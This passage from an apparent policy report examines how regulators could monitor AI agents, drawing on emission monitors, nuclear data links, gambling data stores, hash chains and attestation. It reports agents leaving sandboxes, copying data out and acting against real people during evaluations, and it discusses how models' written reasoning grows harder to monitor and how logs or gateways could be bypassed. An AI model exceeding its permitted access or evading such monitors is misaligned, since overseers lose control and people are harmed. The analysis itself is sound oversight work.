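| Second filter that keeps 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 810 | 100,000 | 0.8% | 190 |
| Classifier only on attempts to pass access controls | 450 | 1,000 | 31% | 550 |
| The same, plus a second filter that keeps 10% of false alerts | 405 | 100 | 80% | 595 |

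The second row assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but two AI models trained on similar text may well misread the same things. If the first misreads a crime writer's question about poisons, the second quite possibly will too, which makes the third row more realistic. A second filter helps most when it uses different evidence, for example when the first reads the conversation and the second checks what the agent did.

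Narrowing the signal reduces false alarms more reliably, but the narrower signal misses more than half of the harmful conversations. For example, someone can coax dangerous instructions out of an ordinary chatbot without ever interacting with an access control. That loss may be acceptable to a regulator concerned with agents breaking into computers, but the narrow signal is close to useless for one concerned with advice on weapons.

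With one broad classifier, a regulator can't avoid the problem by watching the daily total instead of individual alerts, because the total would mostly track the classifier's mistakes. If harmful conversations doubled overnight, the total would rise by 900, or less than 0.1%. If a software update moved the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the total would rise by 100,000.

Few companies publish real alert rates, but IT Brief UK reported figures from a monitor that OpenAI runs on its own staff's use of coding agents. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because employees were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day and fewer than one per 10,000 runs, which a small office could handle.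 OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that employees might have missed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many events both the employees and the monitor missed.

### Visible reasoning as a signal

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text is attractive to anyone designing a monitor because it may show why an agent made a connection, which a connection log doesn't record. If the agent of 3 March had written that it needed to copy the records somewhere its supervisors wouldn't look, nobody would have to wonder whether it was fetching a software component. Stein and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments could link incident data to logs of this reasoning. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI included more monitoring of reasoning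 in its plan of action.

Researchers have regarded chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile for some time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a promising but imperfect way to spot an intention to misbehave, and urged developers to consider how the way they build models might damage it.

By December 2026 there was evidence that AI models were becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) drew on the AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning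 and how far they can control what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, though it noted that both measures are imperfect proxies. OpenAI relies on such monitoring itself, so it has little to gain from this conclusion.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can slowly lose sensitivity, like a probe in a smokestack. If its alerts fall by half over two years, models may be behaving better or their reasoning may be revealing less, and a regulator can't tell which from the count alone. A company could also reduce the alerts, perhaps without meaning to, by training a model in ways that make its written reasoning look more innocent.

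Reasoning text can help an official understand a particular event, but it is a poor basis for year-to-year comparisons. Counts of connections and permission changes have the advantage of not depending on what the model writes about its plans. A label on each alert could show whether the monitor relied on the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, so that officials can see if only one of these sources is producing fewer alerts.

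### Public products and internal use

A well-chosen signal is useless if the feed doesn't cover the system that misbehaves. Both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal training or testing, so a feed limited to public products would have missed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during tests.

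Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal systems can carry more risk than public versions. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. They may also let internal systems read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Regulators can't independently find out that an internal system exists, because it doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public product does.

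Laws in California and New York require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators get only the summaries, without the underlying data or any way to verify them. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, without defining the word. Quarterly reports can also become outdated before the next one is due. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects new tools every day through February. By March it may be a substantially different system, though no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure under the company's own criteria.

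Automatic readings could fill part of this gap, since software can log permission changes and new tool connections as they happen. Model version would be a less reliable reading. Kwon and Casper describe how one internal system can split into several variants, which staff adapt for different purposes, and a company under no pressure from customers has little reason to number them consistently. A regulator might do better to start with an automatic inventory of which models are running, what each is allowed to do and which safeguards are off.

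The law would also need a wider definition of internal deployment than Kwon and Casper's, which covers systems already doing useful work inside the company but not those still under development. Under this definition, they argue that the EU AI Act probably applies to most internal deployment, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service, and both of OpenAI's incidents arguably fall under that exclusion.

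Kwon and Casper recognise that drawing the line elsewhere is difficult. Broad coverage could burden legitimate research, while a broad exemption for research would create a loophole. One way round this is to base coverage on what the model can do during a run. Any run in which a model can use tools would be in scope, whether the company called it research, testing or ordinary work. OpenAI already does something similar. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

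Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing. eWeek put the extra computing for OpenAI's own monitoring at 20% during development. A feed that only counted connections and permission changes would presumably need far less, since it wouldn't use a second AI model to read everything the first one does.

Another advantage of simple counts is that they can reveal problems even when a laboratory is deliberately testing dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations ask models to break into practice targets, and the company had disabled certain safeguards to see what the models could do. A classifier looking for hacking would have raised constant alerts, nearly all of them for behaviour the testers had requested. An uptime reading would have correctly shown that safeguards were off, but the testers had approved that. A count of outside connections from a sealed sandbox would still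 have been useful, because such connections are wrong even in a hacking test.

No list of signals will stay adequate for long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long-running tasks, first released to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring access, the company added monitoring of whole runs, among other changes. A regulator whose specification covered only single actions would also have needed to revise that specification, and public rule-making usually takes longer than a company's engineering changes.

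The feed would also have to cover outside testers like the one in the Gemini case, some of which are government bodies. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that its own agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. A count of connections from sealed sandboxes would therefore have recorded nothing. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time.

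## Deciding where data is collected and who sends it

Once a regulator has chosen a signal, such as connections out of a sealed sandbox, someone has to install a counter, keep it running and deliver the count. A developer that does all of this keeps much of its influence over whether anyone looks, what gets counted, when the report goes out and who gets it. Five designs take parts of the work away from the developer.

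| Design | Decisions it takes from the developer | What the developer can still alter upstream | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's software sends data to a regulator's interface | Whom to tell, and when if the rules set a deadline | Nearly everything: what it records, how it labels each entry, what it leaves out | Low for both sides, apart from checking the data |
| A collector that the regulator controls sits in the developer's systems | All four, for the signals it covers and while it is running | Which activity passes the collector | High: a separate installation at each company, constant upkeep and a new security risk |
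| The developer writes to a sealed store that the regulator can open | When to record and whom to show, plus the option of quietly rewriting old records | What goes into the store | Storage for the developer; staff to search it for the regulator |
| A third party, such as a cloud provider, reports | All four, for whatever the third party can see | Encrypt the content, or move the work to its own machines | Moderate, but the data is coarse and the provider has to report on its customers |
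| Hardware or cryptography attests to the record | None by itself; it makes the records in the other designs harder to fake | What reaches the recording software, and which machines run it | Suitable chips, and official approval of each software version |

The real systems below rarely match one row exactly. Denmark's gambling regulator, for instance, combines a sealed store with cryptographic codes.

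### Quarterly files and live transmission

American power plants and Chinese factories monitor their emissions with similar instruments but send the readings on very different schedules. US plants collect emissions data every hour and report it every calendar quarter (EPA, 2021). Between 2015 and 2019, this covered 3,963 combustion units and about 181 million hours of operation. In China, a national regulation in force since 1 January 2026 requires companies that must have automatic monitors to connect them to the environmental authorities, according to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* (2026). Some must also install and connect video cameras at their main monitoring points so that officials can watch the equipment. If the transmitted data looks abnormal, the company must promptly report this and inspect or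 repair the equipment.

Quarterly filing gives a plant's operator time to find a failed instrument test or a wrong setting before anyone relies on the figures. The operator can also review the whole quarter's data before certifying any of it.

Live transmission makes a company report each reading before it knows which ones will cause trouble. Suppose a live counter had been monitoring the agent of 3 March and had sent a count of one at 02:15. If the company later decided the count should have been zero, it would have to send a correction, and an official could ask why the two figures differed. This check may be more useful to a regulator than the speed, especially if nobody is on duty at 02:15.

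A live feed produces messier data, because a test, a restart or a server missing from the approved list can look like an event. It therefore needs a standard way to correct readings and staff who can tell a fault from a breach. It also doesn't prevent cheating, and the Chinese regulation lists many forbidden ways to falsify readings.

Under a Chinese national standard published in 2016, a terminal in each electric vehicle sends readings such as speed, location and battery condition at least every 30 seconds, and more often when it detects a serious fault. The readings normally go to the manufacturer's server, which forwards them live to government-backed monitoring platforms. The manufacturer has little time to edit the readings, but it still controls the server that relays them. An AI developer that relayed its own agents' logs would be in much the same position.

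An AI regulator can set different schedules for different data. Connections from a sealed sandbox are worth reporting live because someone could stop the run. Total usage mainly helps officials interpret other figures, so it can wait for a quarterly file.

### The Digital Services Act database

The European Union already runs an interface through which companies' software submits records automatically. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a "statement of reasons". It must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early legal and empirical study, coined the term "automated transparency" for this arrangement. In September 2026 the front page of the *DSA Transparency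 Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* explains how platforms submit statements to the database. The platform's software fills in a fixed form, with fields for the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the kind of content, the relevant dates and whether software made the decision. The software can send up to 100 statements at a time. The database confirms each valid submission, and the platform has to try again if it receives no confirmation.

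These checks can catch a missing field or an impossible category, but the platform supplies every answer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not hold the moderated content. An official who reads that a platform removed a synthetic video after human review therefore can't open the content to check that it was a video or that it was synthetic.

Large platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with totals for the same moderation work, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the database against the first reports to use that template. It covers all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The table shows one comparison, for actions that platforms took on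 their own initiative to enforce their own terms. The two columns should be roughly equal.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
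| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", the same phrase the EU AI Act uses for serious incidents. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9, and X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. Prompt submissions were not always accurate. LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted with almost no delay, but their two sets of figures differed by factors of more than 20.

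X's statements were also hard to believe. X labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, and recorded that practically every decision was made without automation and on the day the user posted the content. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but marked no statements in the database as fully automated.

Trujillo and colleagues did not have access to the platforms' internal records, so their comparison can't settle which figure is right in each case, and it doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. They rated X's database entries 1 out of 5 and its periodic report 4.67, and thought the contrast suggested that separate teams handled the two. A similar mismatch could easily arise at an AI company where one team maintains the regulator's feed and another writes the risk reports.

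Automatic submission took away the platforms' choice of who receives the data but left them most of their other choices. An AI version with a field for "type of misaligned behaviour" would probably have the same problem, since each developer would fill it in according to its own judgement. The European experience supports asking for the same figure through two channels, because the researchers found the gaps only by comparing the database with the reports.

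### The nuclear emergency link

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has put its own equipment at the end of the operator's systems. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC staff received readings from the plant by voice. The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System*, a 2022 guide to the system that replaced this arrangement, says that passing on and checking the numbers took too long. Errors were common, and each one could distract experts from the real problem.

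Before designing a replacement, the NRC had to decide its own role in an accident. It decided that its main role was to make sure the plant recommended the right measures to protect people nearby. This led to four groups of readings: the state of the reactor core and its cooling, conditions inside the containment building, the amount of radioactivity escaping, and the weather that would carry it. An AI regulator could also define its role first and then choose its data. If its job is to warn victims, it needs the addresses that an agent contacted, whereas a regulator that decides whether a model may stay in use needs to know more about how often safeguards fail.

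The system has operated since the early 1990s. Software at the plant extracts readings from the plant's computer, puts them in a standard order and passes them to equipment that the NRC provides. NRC regulations require the plant to send data every 15 to 60 seconds while the link is active, and require a test every quarter. Each value carries a quality label, such as "validated", "questionable" or "bad". Because instruments differ between plants, the NRC keeps a library that explains what each data point at each reactor means. The NRC wrote in a 1989 letter that it expected excellent accuracy because no person would have to handle the readings once the link was on.

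But the operator turns the link on. It must do so within an hour of declaring an "Alert" or a more serious emergency, so the automatic readings start only after the company judges that there is one. At other times the NRC receives only tests and exercises. Such a link would have sent nothing about the Medicare breach on 19 June, since OpenAI is not known to have identified the breach until August. For AI, the collector would have to run all the time, with the regulator deciding when to switch it off.

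Another NRC concession lets a plant leave out any listed reading that its computer doesn't already hold. This would work badly for AI. Reactor operators need many instruments for their own purposes, but an AI developer may have no business reason to log every permission change, and the concession would give it an incentive not to start.

The nuclear rules are more useful on how to install such a link safely. If the connection could affect a reactor's safety systems, the plant must fit isolation devices between them. An AI company would have a similar worry about a government box inside its network, because anyone who broke into the box might then reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A connection that lets readings out but nothing in would greatly reduce that risk, though the regulator could no longer adjust the box remotely.

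Data collectors would be harder to maintain at an AI company than at a nuclear reactor. Nuclear plants must notify the NRC at least 30 days before a change that could affect the transmission format. AI companies change their software far too often to give that much notice, and the changes would keep breaking any collector built into an agent's own code. The network gateway, through which traffic leaves the company, probably changes less often. A collector there could keep measuring connections and data volumes across many generations of models, but it would miss anything that agents did to machines inside the company's network.

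### Sealed stores for online gambling

Denmark leaves gambling records with the companies but limits what they can do with them. Each licensed online casino must set up a data store called SAFE, on a server physically separate from its gambling system, and the Danish Gambling Authority can connect to it and copy what it wants. The authority specifies the format of the records. The casino must add each transaction to the store within five minutes and supply a summary of each day by 04:00 the next morning. It must also check its data before reporting it, and failing to meet the requirements is a criminal offence.

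Under this design every game goes into the store, and the company neither decides which games are worth reporting nor waits for a request. Officials still have to open the store and know what to search for, so they, or software they trusted, would have to do much of the work that OpenAI did in its retrospective review.

The five-minute rule has an exception for slot machines and similar games, which casinos report by session and only after the session ends. AI agents can work on one task for days. If a rule treated each run as a session, a connection made in the first hour might not appear in the store until the run finished. To avoid this delay, each record would have to enter the store when the event happens.

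The Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) instructed casinos to correct a wrong stake by adding a cancellation and, if necessary, a new entry, rather than overwriting it. Under the same instructions, a fixed-odds bookmaker that had recorded a 100-kroner prize by mistake had to add an entry of minus 100 kroner. Casinos could not delete faulty data before the retention period ended. Under the current rules that period is five years (12 months in the store and 48 in an archive), compared with a minimum of six months for logs under the EU AI Act.

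Physical separation is even more useful for AI than for casinos, because an AI system may be able to alter its own record, while a roulette game can't. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised an internal server while they were supposed to be confined to a sandbox. If their activity log had been on that server, they might have been able to change it, whether or not they meant to hide anything. The log therefore has to be stored out of reach of both the agents and the staff.

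### What a hash chain can detect

Denmark protects the store with a hash chain. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and finding another file with the same code is impossible in practice. In a chain, each record's code also depends on the code before it.

The Danish version works in four steps:

1. The regulator issues a token, which comes with a start key.
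2. The casino's software combines the key with the first record to calculate a code.
3. That code serves as the key for the second record, and so on.
4. When the token closes, normally after a day, the casino sends the last code to the regulator.

The Danish Ministry of Taxation published a test case with three files. The codes are 64 characters long, but the first eight are enough to follow the test case.

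| Step | Key used | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator issues the start key | – | fb99919c… |
| First file | fb99919c… | 148f1bc4… |
| Second file | 148f1bc4… | a79953be… |
| Last file | a79953be… | 1b14a1da… (sent to the regulator) |

If the casino changes a stake in the first file a week later, the code for that file is no longer 148f1bc4. The second file then gets a different key and code, so the last code no longer matches the one the regulator holds. Deleting the second file or swapping the order has the same effect. The regulator can detect that something in the batch has changed by copying the files and repeating the calculation, but it can't recover the original from the code.

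The records are protected only once the final code reaches the regulator. Until then, the casino has both the start key and the files, so it can edit the first record, recalculate everything after it and send a final code that matches. With daily tokens, the casino has up to a day to make undetectable changes. An AI regulator could issue a token every hour or every minute at little extra cost.

A shorter interval doesn't help if the original record was false. If an agent sends 40 megabytes to an unknown server and the logging software records 4, the chain protects the false figure from later changes. If the software records nothing, every code will still match. Denmark also lets a casino close an unused token by sending the word "empty" in place of a code. This is convenient for a standby server, but a regulator can't tell from that word alone whether the server did nothing or its recorder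 was disconnected.

For AI, the main attraction of this design is that bulky and sensitive logs can stay where they are. OpenAI's review covered about 50 petabytes. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit connection would take around 15 months, while a store that produces one code an hour would send 768 bytes a day. The regulator could hold the codes from the start and ask for the logs of a particular hour if something went wrong. The company could still refuse to hand over the logs or claim to have lost them, but it couldn't pass off an edited version as the original.

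### Reports from third parties

French gambling operators can pay an outside company to keep the sealed store. *Online Gaming Digital Safe software*, a Worldline product page, advertises a service that collects game logs, archives them for six years and makes them accessible to the ANJ, the French gambling regulator, with 99.9% availability for data collection. An operator using the service would need the supplier's help to alter stored records. But the operator is the supplier's customer, and the operator's own systems still produce the data that goes into the safe.

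A third party is more independent when it records events for its own reasons. The card companies that send payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, process the payments anyway, and the shops don't have to report anything. Cloud providers are the nearest equivalent for AI developers that rent computers from them. They meter machines and traffic for billing and security, and a developer can't easily alter those records.

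These meters show relatively little about behaviour. On 3 March a cloud provider could have recorded that a rented machine sent 40 megabytes to an address at 02:14. It would not have known whether an AI agent or an engineer had sent the data, or whether the address was on the approved list. Encryption would normally hide the contents.

The provider's data is therefore better used to check the developer's count than to replace it. If the developer's gateway records 900 gigabytes of outgoing traffic in a month and the provider bills for 1,400, some traffic is probably bypassing the gateway. This comparison would not reveal a 40-megabyte leak, because that is about 0.004% of 900 gigabytes and the two meters are unlikely to agree that closely.

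Some developers have no independent host. Google, for example, runs Gemini in its own data centres, so a report from its cloud division would still come from Google. Other developers could move their riskiest work to machines they own, particularly if only rented machines were subject to reporting. Hosts may also have conflicts of interest, since some have invested in their customers, as Amazon has in Anthropic. A regulator would have to apply the reporting duty to whoever operates the data centre, and accept that for the largest companies this sometimes means self-reporting.

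### Attesting to the recorder

Remote attestation uses a chip to prove which software a computer is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the recording program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with the key. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved version's. The program can then sign each record it produces, so the regulator knows that the record came from the approved program and that nobody changed it in transit.

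Checking the program's hash can reveal changes to the code that a hash chain alone would miss. If an engineer removed the line of code that logs connections to a certain server, the program's hash would change and the regulator's check would fail. With only a hash chain, the modified program would still produce valid codes.

Attestation does not cover activity that never reaches the recorder. A developer could run an approved recorder on one machine and the agent on another, and the recorder would accurately report no connections. Officials need a separate inventory of machines that can run agents, and a rule that those machines may not start an agent without the recorder. The chip is also in the developer's building, where people with time and equipment can try to extract its key.

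The ongoing work comes mostly from updates. Every legitimate bug fix changes the program's hash, so the regulator has to approve the new version before the developer installs it. If approval takes three weeks, a security flaw in the recorder stays open for that time. A small program that only counts connections would need far fewer updates than one designed to interpret an agent's behaviour, and outside experts could read all of its code.

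### A combination for AI agents

For agents confined to a sandbox, the regulator could place a small attested collector at the network gateway and have it send a count of outside connections every minute. Fuller logs would go into a sealed store at the company, with a code sent to the regulator every hour. The data centre operator would report total traffic each month.

On 3 March the count would rise from zero to one by 02:15. An official could open the log for that run, find the address and the 40 megabytes, and phone the company to ask what the agent was doing. By 03:00 the regulator would hold a code for the hour's records, so the company could not later shorten the list of files the agent had sent. If the agent had found a route around the gateway, the live count would have stayed at zero, and the monthly traffic total would probably have been too coarse to reveal the gap.

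The arrangement would have helped less with the Medicare breach. That agent was allowed on the internet, so its connection would not have raised an alert. The sealed store would still have kept a record that officials could search once they had a reason to, and OpenAI could not have narrowed or delayed their access.

A regulator could reasonably require all this of the few companies that train the most capable models, since they already run large-scale monitoring. For a start-up that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model, a government collector would probably not reveal enough to justify the expense. The start-up could instead send a few well-defined counts to an interface like the DSA's, and the regulator could compare them with the model developer's records of the same traffic.

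## Testing the instrument against an independent reference

Suppose the collector at the gateway reports no outside connections for a month. The agents may have stayed in their sandboxes, or they may have found a route the collector doesn't cover. Attestation and hash chains can't show which happened. To check a reading, someone has to compare it with a separate measurement they already trust. Part 75, the rule for monitors at American power plants, sets exact limits on how far the two may differ.

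### Certifying a smokestack monitor

The owner of a plant starts with a monitoring plan. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the rule text, shows much of what the plan contains, including the range of each instrument, the plant's normal operating load and the highest concentration the stack could produce. That last figure determines the monitor's "span", the scale for judging errors in the daily tests. If a plant's coal could produce at most 800 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur dioxide, the owner multiplies 800 by a number between 1 and 1.25 and rounds up, which could give a span of 1,000 ppm. A larger span would loosen the daily test, so the owner needs EPA's approval to use one.

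The monitor then has to pass five tests, and the plant repeats most of them for as long as the monitor is in use. The limits below are the standard ones for sulphur dioxide, but plants with very low concentrations can meet alternative limits for some tests instead.

| Test | What the testers do | Limit | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Feed in two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and one higher | 2.5% of span on each of seven days for certification; 5% in daily use | Daily |
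| Linearity | Feed in low, middle and high gases, three times each | Average reading within 5% of each gas's true concentration | Quarterly |
| Relative accuracy test audit | Measure the real stack gas with separate equipment at the same time | 10% | Every two operating quarters, or every four if the result is 7.5% or better |
| Bias | Check the audit data for consistently low readings | Average shortfall no larger than chance could explain | After every passed audit |
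| Cycle time | Switch between stack gas and known gas, and time the response | 15 minutes to register 95% of the change | At certification |

The gas tests cover most of the path to the analyser, because the known gas passes through the same filters and scrubbers as the stack gas, and through as much of the probe as is practical. The recording software has its own test. According to J. J. Keller's copy of the certification rules, the owner must show that it calculates hourly averages and applies any corrections correctly.

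EPA has 120 days to approve or reject a complete application. If it doesn't answer in time, a monitor that meets the performance requirements counts as certified. If an audit later shows that the monitor should never have passed, EPA can revoke the certification, but only from the date of its notice.

All of this depends on the bottled gas matching its label. The uncertainty in its certified concentration must not exceed 2%. EPA can audit up to four cylinders a year from each participating production site, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology analyses them. Once the site learns that the buyer was working for EPA, it must cancel the bill. EPA then publishes the results.

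### What makes a monitor "out of control"

A monitor is out of control when it fails a calibration, linearity or accuracy test. For a monitor with a span of 1,000 ppm, a daily calibration error above 50 ppm is a failure. J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023) explains that each passed daily calibration test validates the monitor's data for 26 hours, a day plus two hours' grace. If the plant misses the next test, data recorded after that period is normally invalid, even if the monitor was working perfectly.

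Part 60, an older set of federal rules for new industrial sources, is more lenient. Under Part 60, a monitor is out of control only if it exceeds twice its drift limit for five days in a row, or four times the limit once (EPA, 2016). A monitor that drifted to three times its limit for four days would stay in service under Part 60, but under Part 75 it would be out of control after the first test. Part 75 has to support a market in allowances, and EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if plants determine their actual emissions accurately.

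While a monitor is out of control, the owner can't report the monitor's readings or count those hours towards its data availability. The owner can instead report substitute values, switch to a certified backup monitor or a reference method, or route the gas past another certified monitor. The next section covers how substitute values are calculated.

A monitor's readings are generally treated as invalid only from the time it fails a test, which may be long after the fault began. If a monitor passes an accuracy audit in January and fails the next one in July, the readings in between usually still count. Daily gas checks limit how far the analyser can drift between audits, but they can't detect a badly placed probe. An AI regulator could at least mark every reading since the last passed test as doubtful.

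### The accuracy audit and the bias factor

The relative accuracy test audit uses stack gas because, unlike bottled gas, it can be wet and unevenly mixed. Testers measure the stack gas with their own equipment while the plant burns its normal fuel at a normal load, and compare their results with the monitor's. They need at least nine runs, each lasting at least 21 minutes for a gas monitor. They may do extra runs and discard up to three, but the plant must report the discarded results too.

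Here is an invented audit, in ppm of sulphur dioxide.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 500 | 508 | 495 | 502 | 511 | 498 | 505 | 490 | 491 | 500 |
| Monitor | 478 | 481 | 470 | 480 | 482 | 475 | 479 | 468 | 462 | 475 |
| Difference | 22 | 27 | 25 | 22 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 22 | 29 | 25 |

The audit formula adds a margin for chance, called the confidence coefficient, to the average difference:

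confidence coefficient = t × S ÷ √n

relative accuracy = (average difference + confidence coefficient) ÷ average reference value

Both terms in the second formula are positive, whether the monitor reads high or low. S is the standard deviation of the differences (2.92 here), n is the number of runs, and t is a statistical constant (2.306 for nine runs). The confidence coefficient is 2.24 ppm, and the relative accuracy is 27.24 ÷ 500, or about 5.4%. The monitor passes comfortably and doesn't need another audit for four operating quarters.

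Yet the monitor read low in all nine runs. EPA's *Overview* (2015), a chapter from a guide to monitoring errors, points out that a monitor could always read 9% low and still meet a 10% limit. Part 75 therefore added the bias test, which a monitor fails if its average shortfall is larger than the confidence coefficient. In the example, the average shortfall of 25 is far larger than the confidence coefficient of 2.24, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

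Failing the bias test does not put the monitor out of control. The owner can find and fix the cause, which EPA prefers, or multiply every later reading by a bias adjustment factor. The factor has to bring the monitor's average up to the reference average, which equals the monitor's average plus the shortfall:

factor × monitor average = monitor average + average shortfall

factor = 1 + (average shortfall ÷ monitor average) = 1 + 25 ÷ 475 = 1.053

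The correction raises a later reading of 400 ppm to about 421. If the plant's flow readings are right and the monitor shows 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide before the next audit, the plant reports 10,530 and surrenders 530 more allowances. EPA puts typical corrections at 3 to 4%. Some low-emitting plants can instead use a default factor of 1.111, which corrects a monitor that reads 10% low (1 ÷ 0.9).

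An erratic monitor can pass the bias test with a larger shortfall than a steady one can, because its confidence coefficient is larger. But an uncorrected shortfall can't exceed the confidence coefficient, and the two together can't exceed 10% of the reference average. Under the standard limits, an uncorrected shortfall in the audit can therefore be at most 5% of that average.

The rules on the audit's independence are less strict than the rules on its calculations. Testing firms must conform to an industry standard and have a qualified person supervise on site. But a firm can certify its own conformity in a letter from a senior manager, and failure to conform doesn't by itself invalidate the test. The owner may also repeat the audit as many times as it takes to get a better bias factor. Every completed attempt goes into the quarterly report, so EPA can see the repeats.

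These rules work adequately for sulphur dioxide because they prescribe the measuring method in detail. Testing AI agents for misbehaviour would take much more judgement, which is a good reason for the regulator to choose the testers. The regulator should also pool the results of repeated tests, so that a company can't keep testing until it gets a lucky score.

### Why the rule leaves high readings alone

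A monitor that reads low saves its owner money, because the plant surrenders fewer allowances than it should. If the monitor reads high, the plant surrenders too many, so EPA can leave the owner to look for the fault. EPA still advises owners to check for errors in both directions, and a monitor that reads far too high will fail the 10% limit. EPA is also concerned about under-reporting by plants that use alternatives to continuous monitors, and those alternatives need safeguards against it.

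The bias test also has at most a 2.5% chance of finding low bias in a monitor that has none, and EPA describes the test as "very forgiving".

Leaving high readings alone makes sense when every extra ton recorded costs the operator money. An AI developer would pay nothing for an extra recorded connection, unless the law attached a fee or penalty to the count. It might fix an overcount to protect its reputation, or it might be content to let officials sort through false records and possibly miss a serious event. A rule for AI should therefore test for both missed events and false ones.

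### Building the test for AI

The power-plant tests have fairly close counterparts for AI.

| Power plant | AI system |
|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | A written record of each signal's definition, collection point, software version and alert threshold |
| Daily check with known gases | A few seeded test events, plus harmless activity that the instrument should ignore |
| Linearity check | Bursts of 1, 100 and 10,000 seeded events |
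| Accuracy audit | A second recorder on the same traffic, or a sample that independent reviewers label |
| Bias adjustment factor | 1 ÷ the share of seeded events that the instrument recorded |
| Recertification | New tests after a change of model, classifier or logging software |

A seeded test event is a known event that someone places in the monitored system to see whether the instrument records it. For the connection counter, the regulator could set up a server not on the approved list. A script inside the company's system would contact it at times only the regulator knew in advance and send, say, 40 megabytes. Officials would look for each connection in the feed, then subtract the ones they found from the company's count.

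A seeded event has to start where a real one would. If the tester wrote a line directly into the log, the test would skip the step most likely to fail, just as feeding gas straight into an analyser skips the probe. Seeding events in bursts shows whether the recording software merges repeated attempts into one.

Seeding is awkward in a sealed sandbox because a test connection can get out only if someone opens a route. The tester could open a route only to the regulator's server, use a simple script in place of a model, and close the route before any agent runs. Testing a misuse classifier is also awkward, because a realistic request for help with a weapon might produce a dangerous answer. Testers may have to use milder requests, which may be easier or harder for the classifier to recognise than real ones.

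Seeded events show how an instrument responds to things a tester thought of. Checking it against real activity needs something closer to the accuracy audit. For connections, an independent team could attach a second recorder to the same cable for nine one-hour periods and compare all the traffic the two devices logged. Because it covers all traffic, the test would work even if nothing went wrong during those hours.

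A classifier has to be tested against human judgement instead. Reviewers would take a random sample of real conversations and label each one as harmful or harmless without seeing the classifier's output. Labelling 400 randomly chosen alerts would show the share that are real to within about five percentage points. Finding missed cases this way is much harder because real harm is rare. In the earlier example of a billion conversations a day, the classifier missed 100 harmful ones, or about one in every 10 million that it didn't flag. No review team could read enough randomly chosen conversations to find them. Reviewers would therefore use the labelled sample to measure false alerts and seeded events to estimate misses.

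### Estimating the missing events

Suppose the regulator seeds 200 events and the instrument records 170, a capture rate of 85%. With only 200 trials, the true rate could plausibly be a little higher or lower. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

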